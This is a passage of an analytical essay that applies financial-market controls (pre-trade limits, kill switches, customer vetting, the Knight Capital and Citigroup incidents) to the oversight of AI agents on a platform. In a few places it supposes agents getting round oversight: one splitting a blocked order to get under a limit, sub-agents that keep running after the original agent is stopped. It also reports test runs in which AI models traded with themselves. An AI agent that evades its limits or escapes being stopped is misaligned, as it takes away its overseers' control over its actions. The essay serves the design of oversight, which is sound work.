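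The platform could adapt much of the list in Article 22 to agents. It could ask what the agent is for, who built it, which services it will use, how many actions it is likely to take, and whom to contact if it goes wrong. A platform with a million users could not interview each of them, as a broker might with 50 trading firms, but it could verify most users automatically, give new agents low limits, and investigate further when someone asks for higher ones.

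The platform should also find out whether its customer is the final user. Suppose a travel agency opens one account and gives an AI agent to each of its 3,000 clients. If the platform checks only the agency's directors, it will know about as little about those clients as Wedbush knew about the traders using its customers' accounts. It could require separate approval for every user, as the US rule does for traders. Under the European approach, it could let the agency check its clients, provided the agency's checks were as good as the platform's own and each client's actions were labelled separately.

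#### Recording which agent and version acted

The customer's name does not explain why an agent behaved as it did. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that agents built on the same system can have different tools and can behave differently because of their prompts. A useful record would therefore include the model version, the agent's standing instructions, its tools and permissions, and what the user asked for.

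Suppose the shopkeeper's agent ordered ten crates in March and ten thousand in April. With these details, the platform could check whether the shopkeeper had asked for something different, someone had edited the instructions, or a new model had interpreted the same request differently. The platform could not tell which had happened if the log contained only the shopkeeper's name and the order.

Investment firms must approve and record every material change to a trading algorithm, with the time it was made. ESMA suggests that they consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine learning component or replacing an outside supplier. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An agent platform has the additional difficulty that it may not know a model has changed if the developer updates it without changing its name. The platform would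 need the developer to provide fixed version numbers, or at least notice of updates.

#### Agents that start or hire other agents

An agent may divide a task among other agents, which Chan and colleagues call sub-agents. They note that an agent could call copies of itself or program a new agent. Each sub-agent is one more thing that can malfunction or be attacked, and stopping the original agent may not stop the others. The researchers wrote in 2024 that methods for detecting when an agent had created a sub-agent were lacking.

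The rules on sub-delegation could be adapted for sub-agents that run on the same platform as the agent that started them. The platform could give each sub-agent its own code, linked to that agent and to the customer, so that it could stop one sub-agent or the whole group. It should not let a sub-agent use the original agent's login without a separate label, because the sub-agent would then be as hard to identify as Nagaicevs was behind the trading firms' accounts.

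An agent might also hire another company's agent. For example, the shopkeeper's agent could pay one to negotiate with suppliers. This is closer to sub-delegation in finance, because access passes to somebody else's system. A platform that followed Article 22 would allow this only if the other company checked its users and agents at least as carefully as the platform checks its own. If the platform couldn't confirm this, it could refuse to let its agents share access with outside agents.

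The comparison is weaker on responsibility. In finance, the party receiving access is normally a person or firm that regulators can pursue. A sub-agent is software, so passing it a task adds no one new who could be held responsible. Its identifying code should therefore always be traceable to a customer. Blocking only the code would achieve little, because the customer could start an identical agent with a new code in seconds, whereas traders at Wedbush whose codes were disabled had to find a firm willing to issue them new ones.

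### Agent identifiers and "know your agent"

Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers as one of three ways to make agents' activity more visible, along with live monitoring and activity logs. An outside service could use an identifier to recognize that it was dealing with an agent, and which one. For example, an agent could attach an ID to each request it sends to an airline's booking system. Watermarks, which mark text or images as AI-generated, do not cover actions such as buying a ticket. The researchers wanted more study before adoption, including of the effects on privacy and the concentration of power.

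Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reported that "know your agent" checks for agents that trade might join the "know your customer" checks that financial firms already carry out. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer he interviewed, argued that the first question in a dispute may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, before who is liable. The parties would need to prove that the agent had authority to act, which version of it acted, what controls applied, and whether it departed from its instructions.

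Aristidou expects future legislation to call for logs that reveal tampering, digitally signed statements, and credentials that other firms can verify, and she thinks these will become a normal part of financial markets. Adoni, a lawyer, expects the checks to raise firms' compliance costs, but his article does not identify any regulator that has proposed a rule requiring them.

Some simpler tools are already in use. Many online services issue limited permissions to outside software, which let the service distinguish that software's requests from the user's own. A permission usually identifies the application, but not the model version or any sub-agents. The broker Robinhood told Adoni that its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. Such a record would help settle many disputes, but it might not show whether the model had changed.

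An identifier also helps only when the agent presents it. If an agent logs in to a website with its user's password and clicks through the pages as a person would, the website may have no reliable way to detect the agent. The platform running the agent has that information, so it is better placed than the website to keep the record.

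## Setting limits and checking actions before they take effect

Even a well-vetted customer will sometimes send a bad order, because people mistype and software breaks. The Market Access Rule and RTS 6 therefore require brokers to run automatic checks, known as pre-trade controls, on orders before they reach a venue. Most of these checks reject an order if its price, size or value, or the number of orders before it, exceeds a limit the broker has already chosen. They do not assess whether the trade is a good idea.

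SEC staff said in their 2014 answers on the rule that the US requirement applies whether a trader types an order or a program generates it. They accepted manual checks only for orders that people handle by hand from start to finish, such as one a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person.

### What each control catches

Article 15 of RTS 6 lists pre-trade controls in more detail than the Market Access Rule does, and Article 20 requires brokers to apply them to every client with direct electronic access (DEA). The table combines the controls from RTS 6 and the Market Access Rule, with invented examples.

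| Control | An order it stops | An order it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital threshold | One that would take a customer's total above $10 million | A mistaken $3 million order from a customer well below its limit |
| Price collar | A bid of $2,000 for a $2 share | A hundred times too many shares at the right price |
| Maximum order value | A $50 million order from a customer that normally sends $50,000 orders | A $50,000 order sent a thousand times |
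| Maximum order volume | An order for five million shares that rarely trade | A modest number of very expensive shares |
| Message limit | Thousands of orders and cancellations a second | One enormous order |
| Repeated execution throttle | The 101st run of a strategy with a limit of 100 | The first 100 runs |

SEC staff use "credit" for limits on customers and "capital" for limits on the broker's own trading. The broker has to set an overall credit limit for each customer and, where appropriate, narrower limits for particular industries or securities.

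When the SEC wrote the rule, it rejected one commenter's request that brokers count only completed trades towards these limits. Brokers must count orders as customers enter them, because a fast program can build up exposure very quickly. But some strategies place many orders and expect few to execute, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate their risk. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders using a reasonable model of how many will execute, provided they keep checking the model's accuracy.

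Price collars catch some mistakes that limits on order value and volume miss. In an example from the SEC, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 accidentally orders 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a value limit would not distinguish between them. A volume limit would not stop the mistaken order because it is for fewer shares. A collar would reject it because $2,000 is far from the market price. RTS 6 requires collars over a period of time as well as on single orders, since a series of orders can move a price a long way in small steps.

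Message limits count every instruction to place, change or cancel an order. A program that places and cancels orders all day without buying anything might stay within its spending limits while flooding the venue with messages.

The throttle on repeated executions counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repeats, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The Market Access Rule requires controls against duplicate orders and against orders that exceed price or size limits "over a short period of time", but it does not require this kind of throttle. Commenters worried that brokers would reject intentional orders that looked like duplicates. The SEC replied that the controls only had to be reasonably designed, and that brokers should consider the type of customer and its past trading when setting them.

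Some pre-trade controls are yes-or-no checks that involve no amounts, such as blocks on securities a customer may not trade and on orders that would break a trading halt.

ESMA expects firms to apply all five controls named in RTS 6 (price collars, value limits, volume limits, message limits and throttles) to every instrument they trade by algorithm. A firm may leave out a control if it is irrelevant or if another control already serves the same purpose, but it has to justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. It may not rely solely on the venue's checks.

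### A small order, repeated

The controls overlap because each one misses some faults. Suppose a customer's algorithm should buy $40,000 of shares once, but a faulty update makes it place the same order 20 times a second. The broker allows orders of up to $500,000 and 50 messages a second, and the price is normal. Every order passes those checks, even though the algorithm is spending $800,000 a second.

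A throttle set at 100 repeats stops the algorithm after 5 seconds and $4 million. If the broker has only a $10 million credit limit, the algorithm stops after 250 orders, or 12.5 seconds. If the broker has neither control and its staff take two minutes to notice, the total reaches $96 million.

The throttle does better here, but it still lets through a hundred times what the customer wanted. The broker could set it at 10 repeats, which would stop the algorithm after half a second and $400,000 of orders. However, that would also halt any customer's software that properly splits a large purchase into 50 pieces.

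The credit limit works better than the throttle if the customer accidentally starts ten copies of the faulty algorithm and the throttle counts each copy separately. Together the copies spend $8 million a second, so they reach the $10 million limit in 1.25 seconds, when each has run only 25 times. A broker therefore needs at least one limit that covers everything a customer does.

Discounting open orders can weaken that limit. Faulty orders count in full if they execute at once, but if they sit unexecuted at the exchange and the broker's model counts them at a tenth of their value, the algorithm can place 2,500 orders worth $100 million in just over two minutes before it reaches the limit. A sudden price move could then cause many of them to execute. The model may be accurate for the customer's normal trading, but the customer's past behaviour is a poor guide during a malfunction.

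### Hard blocks, soft blocks and sliced orders

A pre-trade control can reject an order outright or prompt the trader to reconsider it. ESMA calls the first a hard block and the second a soft block. It says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones.

Traders may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first thoroughly reviews the limit behind it. Risk management and compliance staff must take part in any change. ESMA does not accept a control as a hard block if a trading desk can let orders through it.

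RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the decision, and a designated person has to authorise it.

A soft block has a lower threshold and gives a warning. For instance, a broker might warn a trader about any order above $1 million and refuse any order above $5 million. ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to continue, such as re-entering the order's details. It also wants staff who monitor trading to see these warnings, particularly when one trader triggers several.

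FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, describes similar good practice. Firms write down the steps for handling orders that trigger a soft block, staff record why they released an order, and a supervisor separately reviews their reasons.

#### Why checking the slices is not enough

Traders often use software to divide a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, because a sudden large purchase or sale can move the price against them. If the firm checks only the child orders against its limit on order size, it can miss a mistake in the parent order. Suppose a trader wants to buy $2 million of shares but types $200 million, and the software divides the order into 2,000 child orders of $100,000. With a limit of $500,000 per order, all 2,000 would pass.

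ESMA says that checking only child orders does not meet its expectations. It expects firms to apply limits at three points:

- **The parent order.** A $10 million limit would stop the $200 million order before the software divided it.
- **Each child order.** This catches software that divides a correct order wrongly, for example into one slice of $1.9 million and several tiny ones.
- **The running total of child orders.** If the parent order is correctly set at $2 million but the software gets stuck in a loop, this check stops it after 20 slices.

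ESMA also says that traders should not be able to get a blocked order through by splitting it themselves. But people may have ordinary reasons for splitting a blocked order, as happened at Citigroup's London firm in May 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator that oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms, describes the incident in its *Final Notice* (2024). A client was moving its shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order.

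Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted it. Two million shares reached the closing auction with no price limit, and the rest missed it. Nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The share price fell back the next morning, leaving the firm with a $2.7 million loss.

Splitting the order was not improper in itself, and Citigroup later concluded that its systems should have been able to split it automatically. The damage came from sending one side of a two-sided trade without a price limit. The exchange's size limit could not catch this because it applied to each order separately.

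### Choosing limits low enough to matter

Neither regime specifies what a broker's limits should be. SEC staff accept that choosing a dollar figure takes business judgement, but they expect the broker to be able to show why it chose that figure, how the figure "meaningfully limits" its exposure, and how it checks that the figure is still appropriate.

ESMA expects firms to set limits using a written method supported by data. The method should cover the type of trading, the instruments and venues, current prices, how easily the instruments trade, and how much risk the firm can tolerate. Traders, risk managers and compliance staff should set the limits together. Traders know the market best, but they lose the most when a limit blocks a profitable order.

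#### Merrill Lynch

The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) announced a settlement over limits that were far too high. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, more than 60 times the daily volume. Merrill Lynch set other limits as high as 25 million shares, then cut them to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

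The SEC found that Merrill Lynch disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Two of its erroneous orders caused share prices to fall 99% before recovering within seconds. Another lowered Google's share price by nearly 3% in less than a second.

Merrill Lynch had the right kinds of control, but its reviewers did not consider whether the limits were low enough to be useful. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the SEC's order, the firm's trading orders passed through hard blocks on quantity, value and price and a check for duplicates. The firm periodically reviewed these controls, confirmed that they would block an order above the limit, and concluded that they were working as expected.

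Lower limits would not have solved every problem. In September 2012, a customer asked Merrill Lynch to buy 200,000 shares of Tyco over the course of a day, and a trader accidentally sent the whole order for immediate execution. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. The quantity was correct, so a simple size limit low enough to block this order would also have blocked the purchase the customer wanted. The firm needed a limit on how much it would send to the market at once. FINRA's list of effective practices includes a control of this kind, which blocks orders to trade at the market price if they are too large relative to a security's average daily volume.

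Merrill Lynch neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

#### Keeping limits up to date

A limit that was sensible when the broker set it can become useless if the customer or the market changes. FINRA reports that some firms raise a limit during the day and have no process to ensure that it returns to its old value. Other firms use several control systems but fail to consider them together, so they might miss a customer who sends a reasonable number of messages through each connection but far too many in total.

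ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the results when they revise their limits. A control that never triggers may be too loose, and traders may learn to ignore one that triggers all day. Firms should also test controls before using them, after any major change to the algorithm behind them, and after an incident suggests they may not work.

Before deploying a new algorithm, a firm must limit how many instruments the algorithm may trade, how many venues it may use, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. The regulation's preamble recommends setting these limits cautiously and monitoring the algorithm more closely at this stage.

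ESMA asks firms to consider the full range of signals that might drive an algorithm, including those from generative AI and other systems whose output can vary for the same input. It does not say how this should change the numerical limits. Firms could sensibly base limits mainly on what the customer can afford and the market can absorb, since the software's past behaviour may not show everything it could do.

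### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes in unusual detail how each control performed.

The trader was hedging part of a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the firm's order system and typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. The system turned this into 349 orders across 13 countries.

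The trader then checked one field that should have displayed the basket's value. But a data feed was down, and the system had substituted a price of −1 for the real index price of about $7,684. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct value.

At 8:56 a.m., a single pop-up box listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling. The system let the trader override all the soft blocks without reading the rest, and the trader did. A soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million had also triggered, but it displayed only a message that the system could not find the total because it lacked market data.

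The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final confirmation box then displayed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Another seven orders failed because of missing data or market holidays. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day.

Further controls suspended 242 orders once selling had begun. By the time the trader found the mistake and cancelled everything at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

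#### The missing limit

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, and the gradual algorithm greatly reduced the harm from the rest. But the blocks checked each order separately, so they removed the 58 orders that were far too large and let the other 291 continue, even though a basket containing that many such orders is almost certainly a mistake as a whole.

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had never introduced one in London. The London desk had a different hard block, which compared orders with a share's average daily volume, but the firm applied it only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms. Applying it to this basket would also have stopped every order in the basket.

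Some of the existing limits were too high. The hard block on each order in a basket was set at $2 billion, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after an order arrived. Citigroup had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The FCA found that the 5% limit would have suspended more orders.

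Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added a basket limit of $4 billion in London, the same as New York's. That limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A smaller error, such as one extra zero, would have created a $580 million basket, which is well within the limit. Soft blocks have to catch mistakes of that size, so it matters whether traders read them.

The Prudential Regulation Authority noted that traders could easily "click through" Citigroup's warnings. Requiring the trader to retype the basket's dollar value, as ESMA now suggests for soft blocks, would probably have exposed the error. A backup source of prices, which FINRA recommends, would also have helped. If a system cannot calculate an order's value, it could refuse the order.

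The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems separately instead of following test orders through all of them. Following orders all the way through could have revealed the gap between the order system and the algorithm that received its orders. The regulator had repeatedly told the firm about weaknesses in its trading controls since 2018.

When the FCA (2024) announced its fine, it said that Citigroup had not disputed its findings. ESMA's 2024 review of pre-trade controls followed up on what it calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics. Citigroup's orders reached exchanges in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, so this was evidently the event that led to the fine.

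The errors described at Merrill Lynch came from its own handling of customers' orders, and Citigroup's trader was hedging for the firm, so neither case was about a customer's algorithm. The cases are still good evidence of how limits fail, since a $2 billion limit is equally loose whoever sends the order. They are weaker evidence of how well a broker can set limits for software that it did not write and whose purpose it may not fully understand.

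### What a number can limit for an AI agent

These controls would transfer easily to an agent that buys things. Suppose crates cost the shopkeeper $40 each, and the shop normally orders ten at a time. The platform could set these limits for the purchasing agent:

- a hard block on any order above $2,000
- a soft block above $800, which asks the shopkeeper to confirm
- a total of $5,000 a week across all suppliers
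- a maximum price 20% above the last invoice
- a pause after three identical orders in a day

The mistaken order for ten thousand crates would cost $400,000, so the hard block would stop it. An order for 45 crates would cost $1,800, and the platform would ask the shopkeeper about it. An order for 18 crates would go through even if the shop needed only ten. The limits don't ensure that the agent orders the right amount, but they cap the weekly cost of its mistakes.

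The platform should count orders when the agent places them. If the wholesaler sends one bill a month, a limit on payments might not take effect until the agent had been overspending for weeks. The SEC counts orders entered instead of completed trades for the same reason. The weekly total is also necessary because an agent whose $3,000 order fails may try two orders of $1,500, perhaps only to finish its task.

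A maximum price is harder to set for many ordinary purchases than for shares, which have a public price throughout the trading day. The wholesaler's crates at least have a previous invoice, but an agent looking for a used van or a hotel room during a festival may have no reliable price for comparison.

Suppose the shopkeeper has another agent that answers emails and organises files. The platform could limit it to 30 emails an hour and 100 file changes a day. Those limits would stop the agent if it got stuck in a loop or started writing to every address in the shop's records. But it could still send one supplier the prices another had offered in confidence, or delete the only copy of the shop's lease, because each of those mistakes takes only one action.

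Numerical limits can reduce harm that grows with money, quantity or speed, such as overspending, bulk messaging, overloading websites and, if the platform counts deletions, mass deletion. They are much less useful when the harm depends on what a message says, who receives it, or whether anyone can undo the action. Limiting an agent to one email a day would give it fewer chances to make such a mistake, but it would not make any particular email safer.

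For these actions, the yes-or-no checks are a better model. Just as a broker blocks securities that a customer may not trade, the platform could let the agent edit only one folder or email only addresses the shopkeeper has approved. It could also keep old versions of files and hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so the shopkeeper could cancel them. The agent could still send an approved supplier the wrong prices. To catch that, a person or another program would have to read the email and judge it, which is a different task from comparing a number with a limit.

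#### Asking the user to confirm

A soft block depends on somebody thinking about the warning, and in trading that person is the trader. An agent platform would have to send the warning to the user, because letting the agent approve its own orders would provide no separate check.

Sending every doubtful action to the user also has drawbacks. People use agents partly to avoid making each decision themselves, and a shopkeeper who receives 60 requests a day may start approving them without reading. At Citigroup, a professional trader entering an order worth billions of dollars overrode hundreds of warnings in one click. A platform would do better to ask rarely and put the total cost or most serious consequence at the top of each request. It should reserve hard blocks for actions the user would almost never want.

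### Research on checks for AI trading agents

Two papers from 2026 examine pre-trade checks for trading agents built on AI models. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system that permits an action only if a program can prove that the action complies with the firm's rules. Compliance staff first write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. An AI model translates the rule into Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When an agent proposes a trade, the system fills in the amounts and uses Lean's proof checker to confirm that the trade satisfies every rule. If the checker cannot confirm this, the system blocks the trade and records why.

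This approach is attractive because the final check does not depend on an AI model's judgement. The checker always gives the same result for the same trade, even though the agent may be unpredictable. Rashie argues that filters based on AI models cannot meet the Market Access Rule because they might let a bad order through. This misreads the rule, which requires controls to be "reasonably designed", not perfect. The rule's requirement of "direct and exclusive control" concerns who can operate and adjust the controls, so a broker could meet it with an imperfect filter. Rashie also dates the rule to after the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012, although the SEC adopted it in 2010.

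The proposal is a design and a plan for introducing it. Its figure for speed, about five millionths of a second per check, comes from Amazon's tests of a different system, which checks permissions to use computer resources. The paper identifies the translation from English as the main weakness, because a proof shows only that a trade satisfies the rule as the model translated it. The 10% rule, for example, could apply to each trade or to the day's total, and "available" capital might or might not exclude money committed to open orders. If the model chose the wrong meaning, trades that the firm meant to ban would still pass the check. Proof would not have helped Merrill Lynch either, because an order for 4 million shares satisfies a limit of 5 million.

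Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, tested simpler checks and measured what they cost. They built a simulated market and ran 1,680 trading sessions with two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session, the model had either to buy a fixed quantity cheaply or to act as a market maker, continually offering both to buy and to sell. The researchers varied the pre-trade checks and sometimes added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

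Neither model set off a conduct alert in the buying task. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves by placing orders that matched their own earlier ones. Such trades can give a false impression of activity, even if nobody intends it. Without checks or a reminder, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. The checks reduced that number to zero, but only by rejecting any order that would match one of the model's own. As Nandi and colleagues point out, a lack of alerts therefore does not establish that an agent complies with the rules in general.

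The checks also reduced the amount of trading that Sonnet completed on both sides of the market by about 15%. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many different prices Sonnet could quote at once, and only 16 broke the rule against matching its own orders. A broker that looked only at the alerts would have called the checks a success without noticing that the price limit was blocking mostly harmless orders.

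The reminder affected the two models differently. With no checks in place, it cut the number of sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from 10 in 30 to 2. Across the experiment, it had no detectable effect on how much Sonnet traded. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which made it trade less without any detectable benefit. These results come from a simplified market and only two models, so the 15% figure may not hold elsewhere. But a platform could run a similar comparison on its own agents, measuring how many bad actions each limit stops and how much useful work it prevents.

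## Watching live activity and stopping it

Some bad orders will get past even well-chosen limits, so a broker also has to watch orders after they go out and be able to stop them. EU law sets out both duties in detail. The Market Access Rule contains little about stopping orders, but the SEC made its expectations clearer after a fault at the broker Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes.

### Monitoring in real time

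Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm, whenever it is sending orders, to watch all algorithmic trading under its trading code for signs of disorder, including its clients' trading. If a client trades in several markets, the firm has to monitor trading across them.

The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must the firm's risk managers or a separate risk control team. That team may come from an outside company, provided it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. When the algorithm belongs to a client, the people who know it best usually work for the client. The broker's staff may know how the algorithm is supposed to behave only from what the client told them when applying for access.

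The firm's systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it. For example, staff must get an alert if a client's order triggers a circuit breaker, an automatic halt in trading at the venue. Staff must then act "as soon as possible", but the European Commission set no time limit for that. Regulators and venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

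Article 17 adds checks on completed trades. The firm must be able to calculate each client's exposure in real time, and it must compare its own logs with the records of venues and other brokers. If a venue supplies its records in real time, the firm must compare them in real time too. A firm that relied only on its own screens could miss a fault that also affected them.

### Who can cancel orders

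Article 12 of RTS 6 requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel some or all of their open orders in an emergency, at one venue or at every venue they use. A firm must also be able to cancel the orders from a particular trader, trading desk or client. This requires knowing who is responsible for each order, so the identification codes that help investigators after an incident are also needed to stop one.

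Article 14 requires a written policy on using this power, staff training, and a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and it must test its arrangements every year. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change its alert triggers or kill switch logic.

Venues have a similar power under RTS 7, the companion regulation for exchanges and other trading venues. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations:

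- The member, or a client with sponsored access, asks for help because it cannot delete its own orders.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicate orders.
- The venue's operator or a regulator has suspended the member.

The venue must also be able to suspend a member or an individual trader, on its own initiative or at the request of the member, a regulator or a firm that clears the member's trades. This provides a second way to stop a faulty algorithm if the broker is slow or its systems have failed. However, a venue can act only on its own market, while the broker can cancel a client's orders on every market where the client trades through that broker.

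The text of the Market Access Rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires brokers to give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. It does not mention a kill switch or expressly require brokers to be able to cancel orders that have already reached an exchange.

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, goes further in its guidance. Its *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, from 2015, suggests that firms have a way to disable an algorithm or its supporting platform quickly, "with a minimal number of steps", and that they monitor more closely, in real time, after installing new code. In its 2024 guidance on the Market Access Rule, FINRA asked highly automated firms what controls they used, "such as kill switches", to respond to algorithms that misbehave. The 2026 edition omits this question, but that is weak evidence of a change in policy, because FINRA dropped the whole list of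 questions it belonged to and still refers firms to the 2015 notice.

### What a kill leaves behind

Suppose a customer's algorithm mistakenly orders 100,000 shares at $50, and the broker cancels the order after the customer has bought 60,000 of them. The customer avoids buying the other 40,000 but still owns $3 million of shares it did not want. If it can sell them only at $49, it loses $60,000.

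Venues can sometimes cancel completed trades, but a broker cannot count on this. RTS 7 requires venues to be able to cancel trades if their own systems malfunction. For other errors, cancellation depends on the venue's published policy.

Cancelling orders does not stop the algorithm from sending new ones, so the broker also has to block the customer's connection. Blocking the connection without cancelling could leave old orders at the exchange, where they might still execute. Venues therefore require members to test a "cancel on disconnect" command before connecting.

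### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to market.

#### The server that a technician missed

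Knight was updating the router so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange retail order program due to start that day. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so a server that still had the old code would run Power Peg when it received one of the new orders.

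Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were switched on again, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to do so.

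At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems began sending a group of staff automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or while searching for the fault afterwards.

#### Forty-five minutes connected to the market

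When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but this information did not reach the router.

In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. The SEC (2013) described the 4 million as orders when it announced the case, but as completed trades in its formal order. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

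Senior staff noticed at the market opening that a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or produce alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

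Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident or for halting the router. It left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg on incoming orders too.

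Undoing the latest change is a common response to a new fault, but here it was a wrong guess. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the mistake would have cost it little.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, partly because its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC therefore treats the rule's general requirement for reasonable controls and procedures as covering the decision to stop a system, although the rule does not mention a kill switch. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. In one of its trading groups, Knight already had controls that automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded limits on profit and loss, but it had not applied similar controls to the router.

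#### What an earlier stop would have saved

Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second, and a $460 million loss is about $10 million a minute. The table shows the estimated results of stopping sooner, assuming that the trades and the eventual loss both built up at a constant rate.

| Router stopped after | Trades completed | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $0.9 million |
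| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $102 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | 4 million | $460 million |

On this assumption, stopping after one minute would have saved about $450 million. The true saving might have been larger, because the rate probably rose after staff spread the fault to the other seven servers, and because small positions are usually cheaper to sell than large ones.

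The $2 million account limit could have taken effect much faster than any person could have responded. When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. If those positions had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

Knight lost the money getting out of these positions, so even if a stop had worked completely at 10:15 a.m., most of the loss would still have followed. Cancelling unexecuted orders without disconnecting the router would also have achieved little, because the router would have sent more.

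The faulty system was Knight's own, which limits what the case can show about customers' algorithms. Knight had the code, the servers and the error messages, and could have compared the orders leaving the router with the 212 that entered it. The SEC named this comparison as one of the missing controls. A broker watching a customer's algorithm sees only the orders it sends, so faults may be harder to recognise. But because the broker cannot try to repair the customer's software, its obvious response is to cut the customer off, just as Knight should have disconnected its own system.

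### Choosing when to stop and how much

The CFTC warned in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* that regulators and firms had to re-evaluate safeguards designed for human judgement and speed. An automatic trigger is better when the fault is measurable and fast, as at Knight, but a person is better at deciding whether unusual trading has a good explanation, such as a fund selling everything because its investors want their money back.

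The cost of delay should determine whether a broker first stops a customer's algorithm or checks the alert. Suppose a one-minute check would reveal whether the fault is real, and stopping an algorithm that is working properly would cost $50,000 in lost business. If a real fault would cost $10 million a minute, the broker should stop the algorithm first unless the chance of a real fault is below about 1 in 200. If a real fault would cost only $10,000 a minute, the broker should check first unless it is at least 83% sure the fault is real.

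The two methods can also work together. An automatic control could block new orders immediately, and staff could then decide whether to cancel existing orders, what to do about positions, and when to reconnect. RTS 6 already combines them in this way for repeated-execution throttles, which stop a strategy automatically but need a person to restart it.

#### One customer or everyone

Cancelling only the faulty customer's orders does the least harm to others. CQG, a trading software company, built a cancellation page to meet the MiFID II requirement. According to its instructions, *Emergency Controls*, a user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the cancellation to buy orders or sell orders. The user must then confirm the request, which takes a little time but could prevent an expensive mistake, such as selecting the wrong customer.

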